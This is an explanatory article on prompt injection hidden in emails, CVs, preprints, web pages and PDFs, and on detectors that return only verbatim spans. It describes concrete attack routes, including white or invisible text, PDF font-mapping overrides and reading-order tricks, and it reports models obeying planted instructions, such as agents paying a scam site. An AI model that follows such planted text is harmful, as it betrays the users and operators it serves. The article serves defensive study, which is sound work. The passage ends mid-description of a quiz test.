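# Prompt injection in documents and images, and detectors that return only verbatim spans

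## How can text in a document become an instruction to a model?

Prompt injection is text in the data a language model processes that makes the model do something its user or operator did not ask for. The data may be an email, an invoice, a CV or a web page, and its author is often unknown to the people who rely on the model. On 7 October 2026 the security company Barracuda published an analysis of phishing emails that used the technique. Infosecurity Magazine reported that a single message carried two lures. The first was a password-protected attachment for the human recipient, with the password in the body of the email. Opening it would lead to stolen credentials or malware. The second was a passage that a human reader would not see, aimed at the AI assistant that summarises the recipient's inbox. If the recipient overlooked the email, the passage could make the assistant present it as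 legitimate or urgent and so draw the recipient back to it.

The sample looked like internal correspondence, with matching sender and recipient addresses. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on a sender's reputation. The analysis is good evidence that attackers use the technique, but Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already described malicious prompts inside benign-looking emails. One of the October examples was an invoice email with a concealed instruction for the assistant to add a false priority action that changed a vendor's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary might wire money to the attacker.

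### One sequence of tokens

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. An assistant that summarises emails joins the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the email into one sequence for the model. The model can then act on a sentence in the email as if it were an instruction.

The programmer Simon Willison (2022) named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, was told to translate a text into French and instead produced a phrase that the text dictated. The model still did this when Goodside's prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks. Willison took the name from SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. A careless program pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor can type a command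 and have it executed. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

Text in a document can become an instruction because a language model doesn't keep instructions separate from data, as a database can. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". He concludes that nobody may ever be able to eliminate prompt injection as programmers can eliminate SQL injection, and that designers should work on reducing its likelihood and impact.

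Current systems wrap each part of the sequence in role tags, special markers that label it as coming from the operator, the user, or a tool such as a web browser. Training teaches the model to give these roles different authority, and the model is supposed to treat text from a tool as information, never as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the labels survive inside the model. They wrapped identical web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations. Because the text was identical, the classifier could learn only how the tags affect the activations. They then relabelled real user messages as tool output. On four models, the classifier still gave a 76 to 88 per cent probability that the messages were user text. The style of the writing outweighed the tag, and whoever writes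 a document controls its style.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether this affects behaviour, in 1,000 trials where a web page asked an agent (a model that can take actions with tools) to send out a private file. The request succeeded in 2 per cent of the trials where the classifier rated it least like user text, and in 70 per cent of those where it rated it most like user text. The classifier work covers models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and it is not known whether the same holds for much larger ones. In a separate test, ordinary injections succeeded only 0 to 2 per cent of the time on all but one of the models. Ye and colleagues attribute this to models having learned what familiar attacks look like. If they are right, the resistance depends on new attacks resembling old ones.

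A model can mistake text in a document for an instruction even when no attacker is involved. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up a model as an email client, told it never to act on requests found in emails, and asked for a summary. One email was a friendly note about a team-building event that asked the recipient to confirm receipt, and the model sent the confirmation.

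They also proposed a way to measure the failure. Take a task *s*, a piece of data *d* and a short extra request *x*, the probe. Run the model *g* once with the probe among the data and once with it among the instructions, and compare the two distributions of output:

sep(*g*) = E [ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

D is any measure of how much two distributions differ, and E is the average over many examples. A model that runs its two inputs together scores zero, because it behaves the same wherever the probe is placed. Nobody can compute this score exactly for a real model, so Zverev and colleagues built 9,160 test items, each with a word that appears in the answer only if the model carries out the probe. In one item, the task is to judge the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the answer,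 the model has carried out the probe. Among items where the word appears when the probe is in the instructions, the practical score is the share where it disappears when the probe is moved into the data. If the word appears in 80 answers in the first case and in 60 of those in the second, the score is 20/80, or 0.25. None of the 2024 models reached a high score. Better prompts and further training either helped little or made the models less useful.

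A more radical fix changes the model itself. A model normally turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, which is the same whether the token appears in an instruction or in a document. The method in *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of data, so they differ from those of instructions from the first step of processing. Developers can add this to an existing model without repeating its pretraining, and the altered models separated instructions from data better even without special safety training. However, the model still has to learn to treat rotated text as data rather than instructions, so the method doesn't provide a guarantee like the database's.

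### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the attacker is the user. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who asks a sales chatbot for a car quote and tries to manipulate it into a large discount. In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the system and writes something that the system will later process. David C describes a recruiter whose software scores CVs against a job description, and an applicant whose CV contains a hidden line telling the software to approve it.

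*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. When an application fetches web pages, files or emails for a model, anyone who can write one of them can try to steer the model. Researchers had previously mostly assumed that an attacker would type into the model directly. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose sidebar could read the page open in the browser. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. They also listed email as a delivery route, more than three years before Barracuda's October analysis.

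Direct and indirect injection can be hard to tell apart when a user copies a passage from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot without noticing the attack it contains. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call both forms prompt injection without distinguishing them. For documents, though, the distinction is worth keeping because it determines whose wishes the model should follow. In the indirect case, the user is the victim and would want to remove the injected instruction, which is the passage in the document that carries the attacker's request.

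People often use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, which Willison (2024) complained about in a post entitled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, call jailbreaking an attempt to defeat the safety filters built into a model, for instance to extract dangerous information, while prompt injection requires that someone has joined trusted and untrusted text. Ye and colleagues, however, count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged role. A filter that looks for forbidden content is the wrong tool for indirect prompt injection, because whether an instruction is harmful can depend on its source. For example, "Mark this invoice as approved" is a harmless request from a finance manager but a fraud when it comes from the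 invoice.

### As characters or as an image

A document can reach a model as characters or as a picture of the page. In the first case, a program extracts the text layer, which is the characters stored in the file, or, if the page is a scan, optical character recognition (OCR) software identifies the letters. In the second case, the model must be a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a vision encoder converts the image into visual tokens, another component maps these into the numerical space where the language model represents words, and the language model generates text from them.

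Writing on the page can therefore influence the output even if no program has converted it into text that a filter could search. Greshake and colleagues foresaw this in 2023 and constructed an early example of an injection inside an image. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, when a developer sends a PDF, the system converts each page to an image and supplies the extracted text alongside it. An attacker needs to put the instruction in only one of these two versions of the page.

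### A supplier's letter and a detector

In an invented example, a clerk in a company's accounts department asks an assistant to summarise a twelve-sentence letter from a supplier. Most of the letter concerns prices and delivery dates, but sentence 7 gives new bank details for future payments, and sentence 8 is an instruction to any AI assistant to report those details as already verified. The reading model, meaning the language or vision-language model that does the user's task on the document, may summarise sentence 8 with the rest of the letter, or it may follow the instruction. If it follows the instruction, the clerk reads that someone has checked the account and may skip the phone call that would have exposed the fraud.

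A detector is a program or model that checks the document for injected instructions before the reading model uses it. The simplest kind returns yes or no. For the letter the right answer is yes, but that doesn't show the clerk which sentence is at fault, and a system that blocks the letter on a yes also withholds the delivery dates. Another kind writes a free-text report on what it found and why it looks suspicious. People find such reports easy to use, but if the detector is itself a language model, it has just processed sentence 8, which may have influenced what it wrote. Willison described this problem in 2022, reproducing an example by Marco Buono in which a model tasked with spotting injections received text telling it to find none, and it reported none.

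A detector can also return spans. A span is a continuous stretch of the input, given by its start and end. For the letter, the detector would return the positions where sentence 8 begins and ends, and ordinary code could then copy out the passage. A detector restricted to spans can output nothing else, so an attacker cannot make it write sentences of its own. Finding sentence 8 does not settle whether the bank details in sentence 7 are false, so the clerk still has to check them by phone.

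A detector makes prompt injection harder but doesn't guarantee protection, whatever form its output takes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker has to deceive both the detector and the model that reads the text, but they still regard detection as heuristic. David C is even more wary of detectors that block known phrases, because there are endless ways to reword a request.

### Three error rates

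Researchers compare defences by how often they fail, and three rates recur.

The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the assistant receives 50 contaminated letters and calls the bank details verified in 4 of its summaries, the rate is 8 per cent. The rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test of detectors on web pages, counts an attack revised after each failure as a success if any attempt works, and reports first-attempt success separately. Two success rates are comparable only if the attackers got a similar number of attempts.

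The false negative rate is the share of contaminated inputs that the detector passes as clean. If the detector misses 10 of the 50 contaminated letters, the rate is 20 per cent. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) counts an attack as successful only if it gets past the detector and makes the reading model give the response the attacker specified. If the system blocks everything the detector flags, the attack success rate cannot exceed the false negative rate. In the example, the reading model acted on 4 of the 10 missed letters, so the attack success rate is 8 per cent.

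The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags. If it flags 20 of 1,000 clean letters, the rate is 2 per cent. When attacks are rare, even a rate this low can make most alarms false. Suppose the company receives 10,000 letters and 10 are contaminated. With the rates above, the detector catches 8 of the 10 and also flags about 200 clean letters. Only about one alarm in 26 is real, so a clerk will probably stop checking them.

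For this reason *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of existing detectors, reports how many attacks each one catches when its threshold allows a false positive rate of 1 per cent. *PVDetector* (2026) likewise sets its threshold to keep the rate at or below 1 per cent, using 100 harmless queries. That limit allows only one false positive in such a small sample, so the true rate in use could be several times higher. Even if the true rate is 1 per cent, an assistant that reads 20 clean documents for one task has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

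## Who plants instructions in documents, and what are they after?

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing who the attacker was. A job applicant may copy a line from an online forum and hide it in a CV without testing it, while a fraudster may buy the same software as the victim and spend a week testing wordings against it. A defence that stops the applicant may do nothing against the fraudster, so security engineers start from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can do, what they know and what they want. For injected instructions, the threat model mainly needs to state what part of the document the attacker controls, what they know about the system, how often they can try, and what they are after.

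### Building a threat model

The sender of the supplier's letter wrote all twelve sentences, and a job applicant writes an entire CV. On a page of product reviews, a malicious customer controls only one review among many honest ones. An attacker can also leave the visible page harmless and alter the file's structure so that the text layer contains words the page does not show.

Some attackers know only that a model will probably read the document. Others have white-box access, meaning they have the reading model's weights, the operator's instructions and a description of the defence. Grey-box access lies in between. A company that builds on an open-weight model gives every attacker part of that knowledge, since anyone can download the same model and test attacks on it.

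An injected instruction that rarely works can still succeed if the attacker tries it many times. If it works 2 per cent of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. An applicant can send the same CV to hundreds of employers, and the owner of a web page can rewrite it every day. One document can also contain several attempts. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page that contained 24 attempts.

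Unit 42 also ranks attackers' goals by the harm they would cause. Pranks that make a model produce nonsense and attempts to keep automated readers off a website rank lowest. Manipulating hiring decisions or reviews ranks higher. Attacks for money, such as getting a scam past an AI moderator or making an agent pay for something, rank above that, and attempts to destroy data or extract secrets rank highest. The ranking is based on intent because defenders can seldom see whether an attack worked.

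### Three published threat models

Researchers picture the attacker in different ways. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for locating the injected passage in a contaminated document. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) presents a filter of the same name that keeps only the passages most relevant to the user's question. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) studies split-view PDFs, whose extracted text differs from the visible page.

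| | PromptLocate (Jia and colleagues) | MINE (Phan and colleagues) | Split-view PDFs (Liu and Ming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Part of the data, such as some of the reviews on a page | Text among the passages that the system retrieves, but not the user's question or the model's weights | The PDF file and everything in it, but not the user's request |
| Knows | The reading model, the user's instruction, the data and the locating method | The system's architecture but not the defence's settings; in the adaptive version, the settings too | Nothing about the model's weights, the operator's instructions or the software that prepares the file |
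| Attempts | No stated limit; may plant several injected instructions in one document | No stated limit; the adaptive version plants two passages, at opposite ends of the document | No stated limit |
| Wants | The reading model to carry out the attacker's task | The reading model to produce the attacker's chosen output | An answer that is unfaithful to the visible page, with or without a command |

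PromptLocate assumes a strong attacker and a weak defender who cannot look inside the reading model and does not know how many instructions the document contains. The attacker's only limit is that they control just part of the text. Jia and colleagues argue that locating the injected part is unnecessary if the attacker wrote everything. The assumption of partial control holds for reviews and comments, where removing the attacker's words leaves honest ones behind, and the position of the removed words can identify the account that posted them.

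It holds less well for documents with a single author. The applicant wrote the whole CV, but the employer still wants to read the work history without the hidden line. In the supplier's letter, finding sentence 8 is useful mainly as a reason to distrust the rest, because the same fraudster wrote it.

MINE's basic threat model assumes that attackers don't know a few settings, including the number of passages the filter keeps and the model it uses to measure relevance. Phan and colleagues publish their values for these in the paper, so anyone who adopts the method unchanged should assume that attackers know them. The more realistic test is therefore the adaptive attack, built by someone who knows the defence and adjusts to it. On long documents, with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as the reading model, it raised the average success rate from 0.43 to 23.2 per cent.

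The attacker in Liu and Ming's paper needs almost no knowledge, because the attack exploits the software that turns a PDF into text. In their tests, the planted strings were harmless-looking claims or answers instead of commands. The reading model then does what the user asked, but on text the user never saw. This is at the edge of what counts as prompt injection, and a detector that looks for instructions would find none. Liu and Ming note that the same files could also carry instructions.

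### Attacks on the detector

A detector gives the attacker a second target. An attack on the reading model tries to change the answer or the action that the user gets. An attack on the detector tries to change what the detector reports about the document. Attackers will often attempt both in one text, but the two can succeed or fail separately. The detector can fail in four ways:

1. It stays silent. The detector returns nothing for the supplier's letter, and sentence 8 goes on to the reading model. This is a false negative, and it is what most attackers want.
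2. It flags innocent text. This usually happens by accident, but an attacker could also provoke it. If a system deletes whatever the detector flags, a competitor who gets the delivery dates flagged has removed them from the clerk's summary.
3. It passes on planted text. A detector that writes a free-text report might tell the clerk that the bank has already confirmed the account. If another model reads the report, the attacker's words may act on that model too.
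4. It leaks something it has seen. The detector may have the user's request, its own instructions or other documents in front of it, and an attacker may induce it to copy these into an output that outsiders can read.

Restricting a detector to spans is meant to limit planted text and leaks. It does not by itself prevent silence or false alarms.

Attackers have already used injected instructions against models that review content. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained hidden instructions for any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported case of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an ad-checking system in use.

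### CVs

Employers increasingly use language models to screen and rank applicants. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* that this gives candidates an incentive to manipulate the result. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy, who work at the job site Indeed, report finding injected instructions in the summary and skills sections of real CVs. Most told the screening model to disregard its instructions and call the applicant an excellent match, often in stock phrases that circulate online. In every case, the applicant had written the instruction in tiny white letters to hide it from human recruiters.

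To test how well this works, Akdemir and Levy wrote ten injection texts and added them to CVs from 1,564 job-applicant pairings. The texts ranged from blunt commands to pleas on behalf of a sick candidate or a struggling parent. In each pairing, the screening model had found no evidence for at least one of the employer's criteria, and an attack succeeded if it significantly reduced how often the model reached that finding. None of the ten texts worked against OpenAI's o4-mini, or against a weaker model once the prompt included explicit warnings and a defence suited to the task. This is encouraging, but the texts were fixed in advance, and an applicant who could keep revising the wording against the same system would be a harder test.

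Estimates of how many job applicants hide instructions in their CVs vary widely. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), an article from Duke University, describes a study that found hidden instructions in at least 1 per cent of about 200,000 CVs from a hiring platform. In a survey by the recruitment software company Greenhouse, 41 per cent of US job seekers admitted to using prompt injections or hidden text to get past AI filters (Fortune, 2025). The survey counts people instead of CVs, relies on self-reports, and may include applicants who hid only extra keywords, not instructions. The Duke figure is a minimum because it counts only what the researchers' detectors found.

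For an employer choosing a detector, the share of contaminated CVs is the more useful number. The company in the earlier example received 10 contaminated letters in 10,000, and one alarm in 26 was real. If 1 per cent of CVs were contaminated, a detector with the same error rates would catch 80 of the 100 contaminated CVs in 10,000 and flag 198 clean ones, so more than one alarm in four would be real.

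Some hidden instructions in CVs have nothing to do with getting the job. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025), a paper about a tool for finding hidden instructions, describes one that told the model to write a story about Shrek and Donkey. Murray collected 113 documents with hidden instructions by searching the web for phrases common in such instructions. They included 65 CVs, 42 preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), two theses, a book chapter and some blog posts. The hidden instruction in one thesis seemed designed to wreck any AI summary by having the model replace every word with an accusation of cheating. Because Murray searched for known phrases, the collection is good evidence of the range of motives but does not show how common each one is.

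### Papers under peer review

Scientific authors have a similar incentive when they suspect that reviewers will give their paper to a chatbot. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) sorts the hidden instructions in 18 preprints by purpose. Ten were meant to get a positive review and three to get a recommendation to accept, while the most elaborate also specified which strengths the review should praise.

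Hidden instructions can also expose reviewers who break the rules by giving a paper to a model, since the instructions have no effect otherwise. Murray found a preprint whose authors had hidden a request for AI reviewers to include a particular phrase, so that the authors could recognise a machine-written review.

The organisers of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission to detect reviews written with language models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. The instruction told a model to include two phrases in its review, which the organisers drew at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. The chance of drawing any given pair is less than one in ten billion, so a review is very unlikely to contain both phrases by coincidence. The organisers acted only against reviewers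 who had agreed not to use language models at all, and a person checked every flagged review. They found 795 reviews that broke this rule, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 reviewers. They also rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers, people who must review in return for having a paper considered, had broken the rule.

When the organisers tested frontier models shortly before the submission deadline, most of them followed, more than 80 per cent of the time, the hidden instruction to add two phrases to a review. Ye and colleagues found that ordinary injections rarely worked on most of the models they tested. The models and tasks were different, but the organisers' request may explain much of the gap, since it is harmless and doesn't look like a familiar attack. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the method is easy to evade and probably catches only the most careless reviewers, who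 copy a model's output straight into the form.

NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, adopted the method for its 2026 meeting. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, discovered the hidden text when he converted a PDF into a Word document. He assumed that the paper's authors had planted it, flagged the paper, and initially rejected it. He withdrew the flag after finding hidden instructions in a second paper and reading about them online. Auer objects that a trap treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, says that researchers overwhelmingly supported it.

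A detector would have made the same mistake as Auer, if it is a mistake. The organisers' instruction is also prompt injection, since the reviewer did not ask for the phrases. Whether the paper deserves rejection depends on whether the authors or the organisers wrote the instruction, which its wording does not reveal.

### Web pages aimed at agents that can pay

An agent with a bank card or a cryptocurrency wallet gives attackers a more direct way to make money. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company's researchers had found by July 2026. In one, attackers built a website that posed as documentation for a Python library and filled the page with keywords so that it would rank high in searches for the library. The page contained hidden instructions for coding agents to buy a 3-dollar licence key to fix an error.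 It showed human visitors the same payment options.

Zscaler built its own agent, gave it browsing and payment tools, and sent it to the site with no real money at risk. Of the 26 language models it tested in the agent, four made the payment: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler gave the agent no spending limit, to measure the worst case. A limit might not have helped much, because the attackers may have chosen sums of 1 to 5 dollars to stay under typical limits and avoid fraud alerts, Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media. There is no sign that anybody has fallen for this version of the scam, since the money the attackers' wallet had received came in larger amounts than the page asked for.

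The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text told models to treat the fake site as the official one. Two of the 26 models judged the site legitimate, each in a different test. When the researchers supplied the real DeBank site for comparison, every model got it right. An agent that can check a claim against a trusted source has a defence that doesn't depend on spotting the injected instruction.

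Google published a broader survey in April 2026. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injection. Gemini then classified the matches, and people reviewed the results. Many of the injected instructions were pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone. Others promoted a business or tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. The researchers found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, most of which looked like experiments by individual website owners.

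Google reports that malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no absolute number, so the increase could be from a very small base. The archive also leaves out most social media, and searching for known phrases misses unusual wordings. Unit 42, which examined data from its own security products, concluded that attackers are now actively using the technique. Both accounts can be right, because there are many attempts, mostly crude, and very little public evidence of successful ones.

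### Instructions that are not attacks

Most of the passages that matched Google's search phrases were harmless, and many came from research papers and security articles that discuss prompt injection and quote examples. A detector that relies on wording alone will flag these too. Other documents contain real instructions that the model reading them should follow. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant that consults a grammar checker, which replies with advice such as to simplify complex sentences. This instruction comes from an outside source, but the user wants the assistant to follow it.

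Many detectors treat any instruction in the data as an attack. AlignSentinel instead sorts each input into one of three classes, based on how it relates to a higher-priority instruction, which for a document is normally the user's request.

- A misaligned input contains an instruction that tries to override the intended task.
- An aligned input contains an instruction that is consistent with the intended task.
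- A non-instruction input neither supports nor contradicts the task. Plain information belongs here.

AlignSentinel uses a language model's attention maps, which record how strongly the model links each token to every other token. When a text contains a misaligned instruction, the links between that text and the user's request tend to be weaker. A small classifier uses these patterns to distinguish the three classes. For the data, Jia, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write examples for 80 imaginary agents in eight fields, such as coding and shopping. For indirect injection, each agent had about 400 tool responses, half of them misaligned and the rest split evenly between the other two classes. They trained the classifier on eight agents in each field and tested it on the other two.

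The better of AlignSentinel's two versions had an average false positive rate of 1 per cent and a false negative rate of 2 to 3 per cent on three reading models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. DataSentinel, an earlier detector that treats any instruction as an attack, flagged 48 per cent of harmless responses in the entertainment field, though almost none in shopping. Much of AlignSentinel's advantage on false alarms may come from its training examples. Another existing detector, retrained on the same data with aligned instructions marked as harmless, flagged at most 3 per cent of harmless responses in any field, but still missed up to 17 per cent of attacks. An adaptive attack made AlignSentinel miss slightly more attacks, but the altered instructions were much less likely to work on the reading model.

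The same sentence can belong to different classes depending on the user's task. A request to confirm receipt is aligned if the user has asked an assistant to answer the day's mail. If the user asked only for a summary, the assistant should report the request but not act on it. A detector that sees the document but not the user's task therefore lacks the information to classify the sentence.

Some instructions fit none of the three classes well. Google found website owners who ask AI assistants to add useful context when they summarise a page. Unit 42's report opens with a notice telling AI agents to treat the article as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes. The phrases ICML asked for did not stop a model from writing a review, but the reviewer would not have wanted them in it. Business letters also contain many instructions for human readers, such as "Please pay within 30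 days". These are not attacks, and a detector that flags that sentence will flag nearly every invoice.

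## Does the model read the same text as the person looking at the page?

When Sören Auer converted a PDF, he found text that wasn't visible on the page, though his software was working correctly. A PDF holds instructions for drawing a page and, separately, information that software can use to recover the words. The format doesn't require the two to match, so a language model, which often reads the recovered words, can read different text from a person looking at the page.

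### Two paths through one file

A PDF page is mostly a list of drawing commands. Commands that draw text contain numbers called character codes. To draw the page, a viewer looks up each code in the font and paints the shape it finds there, called a glyph. Code 82 might produce a shape that people read as an R.

To recover the text, software must separately work out which character each code stands for in Unicode, the international numbering of characters, usually without looking at the shape drawn on the page. *Extraction of Text Content*, a clause of the PDF 1.7 standard, notes that Unicode values "identify characters, not glyphs" and lists several methods in order of priority. If the font comes with a table that maps its codes to Unicode, the software uses it. Otherwise, it can look up standard character names or, for many Chinese, Japanese and Korean fonts, numbers in a known character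 collection. A file can also state the text of a passage directly. If every method fails, the software may choose any character code.

The separation has ordinary uses. Many fonts draw "ffl" as one joined shape, and the table lets a search for "waffle" succeed anyway. Declared text helps screen readers with passages whose shapes are not ordinary letters. Software also commonly stores text in a different order from the one people read, and sometimes has to, according to the PDF Association, the industry body for the format. A viewer puts each piece at its coordinates, so the page looks right, but a program that follows the stored order can return scrambled sentences.

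Liu and Ming attribute the problem to programs that pass the recovered text to a language model while the user looks at the page, not to a defect in the format, whose standard predates such programs. They set out the conditions for the recovered text and the page to agree. Let V(*D*) be the claims a person can see in document *D*, and X*ₑ*(*D*) the claims in the text that extraction program *e* returns.

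- The extracted text is sound if X*ₑ*(*D*) contains no material claim that is missing from V(*D*) or contradicts it.
- It is complete if X*ₑ*(*D*) omits nothing in V(*D*) whose absence would change the result of the user's task.

A claim is material if it changes the summary or answer the user gets. In the supplier's letter, an extra sentence in invisible text violates soundness, and a lost delivery date violates completeness. The PDF standard requires neither property.

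### Twenty-five gaps in four families

Liu and Ming (June 2026) searched for ways that the text a program extracts from a PDF can differ from what a person sees on the page. They started from a machine-readable catalogue of the objects a PDF may contain and had a language model propose points where programs might interpret the format differently. From these they generated 532 groups of test files and ran them through open-source PDF software. In 72 groups, different programs extracted different text. Liu and Ming merged the groups that had the same cause and kept only those where the visible page stayed stable. That left 25 discrepancies, 14 of which had no close counterpart in earlier research. They do not claim that the list is complete.

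Three of the gaps are semantic overrides, which misuse the font's mapping table or the declared text so that the file's text differs from what the page shows. The clerk could see the supplier's usual account number in sentence 7 while the assistant receives a different one.

The largest family, with 11 gaps, is hidden text. The words are in the file, but the viewer doesn't draw them or people can't see them, for instance because they are transparent, too small or beyond the edge of the page. The white lettering in CVs is one example.

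Three gaps come from differences in reading order. Every word is visible, but the file stores the words in a different order from the page. If a program extracts a price table column by column, a price can end up beside the wrong product. In *Invisible Ink*, a talk to the PDF Association, Wermelinger (2025) illustrated this with "raptor" and "parrot", which have the same letters, so one word can appear on the page and the other in the extracted text.

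The remaining eight are font-decoding splits, in which the font lacks some of the information needed to identify its characters, though a viewer can still draw them. Each extraction program then falls back on its own rules, so some return the right word, others return a rearranged word or unrelated Chinese characters, and a few crash.

Liu and Ming tested the 25 gaps on 16 programs. Ten of these can both draw pages and extract text, so Liu and Ming compared each program's extracted text with its own drawing. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest mismatches, but its text still differed from the page for 9 gaps. Pdfium, the PDF engine in Google's Chrome browser, had mismatches for 22. The other six programs only prepare text for further processing, and between 10 and 20 gaps worked on each. Which gaps work depends on the program's design. For example, five of the ten viewers returned declared text in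 place of the visible words, but none of the six text-only programs did.

### What seven commercial services received

A difference in extracted text does harm only if a model uses that text. To test whether models do, Liu and Ming built one-page documents around each gap and sent them through the official interfaces of seven commercial services, with ordinary requests for a summary or a short answer. They made ten separate calls for each combination and counted a gap as exposed if the model presented the planted content as part of the document at least once. Answers that only warned about hidden text did not count. None of the 1,260 control calls, which used the same documents with the gap removed, produced the planted content.

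Every service was exposed, with the number of gaps ranging from 12 for Google's Gemini 3 to 21 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Counting a single success in ten as exposure made little difference, because 161 of the 169 combinations of gap, service and task that ever worked did so at least eight times in ten.

The results varied more with the software that prepares the file than with the model. The table shows how many of the 25 gaps reached three of the models by different routes, in tests that began in March 2026.

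| Model | Official interface | Another cloud provider | Web chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 17 (Microsoft Azure) | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | Not tested | 0 for up to 80 pages, 21 at 120 pages |

Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ greatly in ability but were exposed to the same 15 gaps, presumably because all three received files from the same software. Running a model on one's own computer did not help either, as two popular desktop applications, Ollama and LM Studio, passed planted content to the local model for 16 and 17 gaps respectively.

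Gemini's web chat looked immune to hidden text until the documents got long. Its behaviour on short files suggests that Google's software converts pages into images, which contain only what a person could see. At 120 pages it apparently switched to text extraction, perhaps to save money, with no sign to the user. A buyer who tests such a service on a two-page sample won't learn how it treats a long contract.

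Some services give the model both the extracted text and an image of every page, as Anthropic does for Claude. OpenAI's developer documentation, *File inputs*, explains that its models with vision also receive both. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 repeated planted content even though they had the images. OpenAI lets developers lower the detail of the images, but the model always receives the extracted text. For Word files, OpenAI's interface sends only text, so the model has no picture of the page to compare it with.

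### Why filtering hidden text is not enough

One precaution is to remove text that a person cannot see. OpenDataLoader, an open-source extraction program, is advertised as filtering out such text, but it blocked only 3 of the 11 hidden-text gaps in Liu and Ming's tests. The Kimi K2.6 service dropped most standalone hidden paragraphs but let through short hidden additions to a visible line.

Even a perfect filter for invisible text would leave 14 of the 25 gaps open, because overrides, reordered text and font tricks add nothing invisible to the page. For example, the account number a clerk sees and the different number the model reads can occupy the same spot, so there is no hidden passage to remove.

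Liu and Ming therefore wrote a scanner that ignores the wording and looks for structures in the file that can make the text a model reads differ from the text a person sees. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper, while rendering the pages and running OCR on them takes more than 20 seconds. It flagged semantic overrides in 0.46 per cent of 5,000 PDFs from the web. It flagged font problems in 6.8 per cent of 4,722 academic papers, and all 30 flags they checked by hand were harmless side effects of typesetting software. The scanner can select files for a slower comparison, but using it alone would block too many good files.

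### The sixth problem in the quiz

Extra text can mislead a model even if it contains nothing that looks like an attack. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) reports a small test with two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, each showing five problems and an optional challenge. The second version also had invisible additions in its text layer, including requests for an AI solver to name its provider and version and to provide a cryptographic signature, and a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation. Howard gave each version to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex in fresh sessions and asked for a complete answer sheet.

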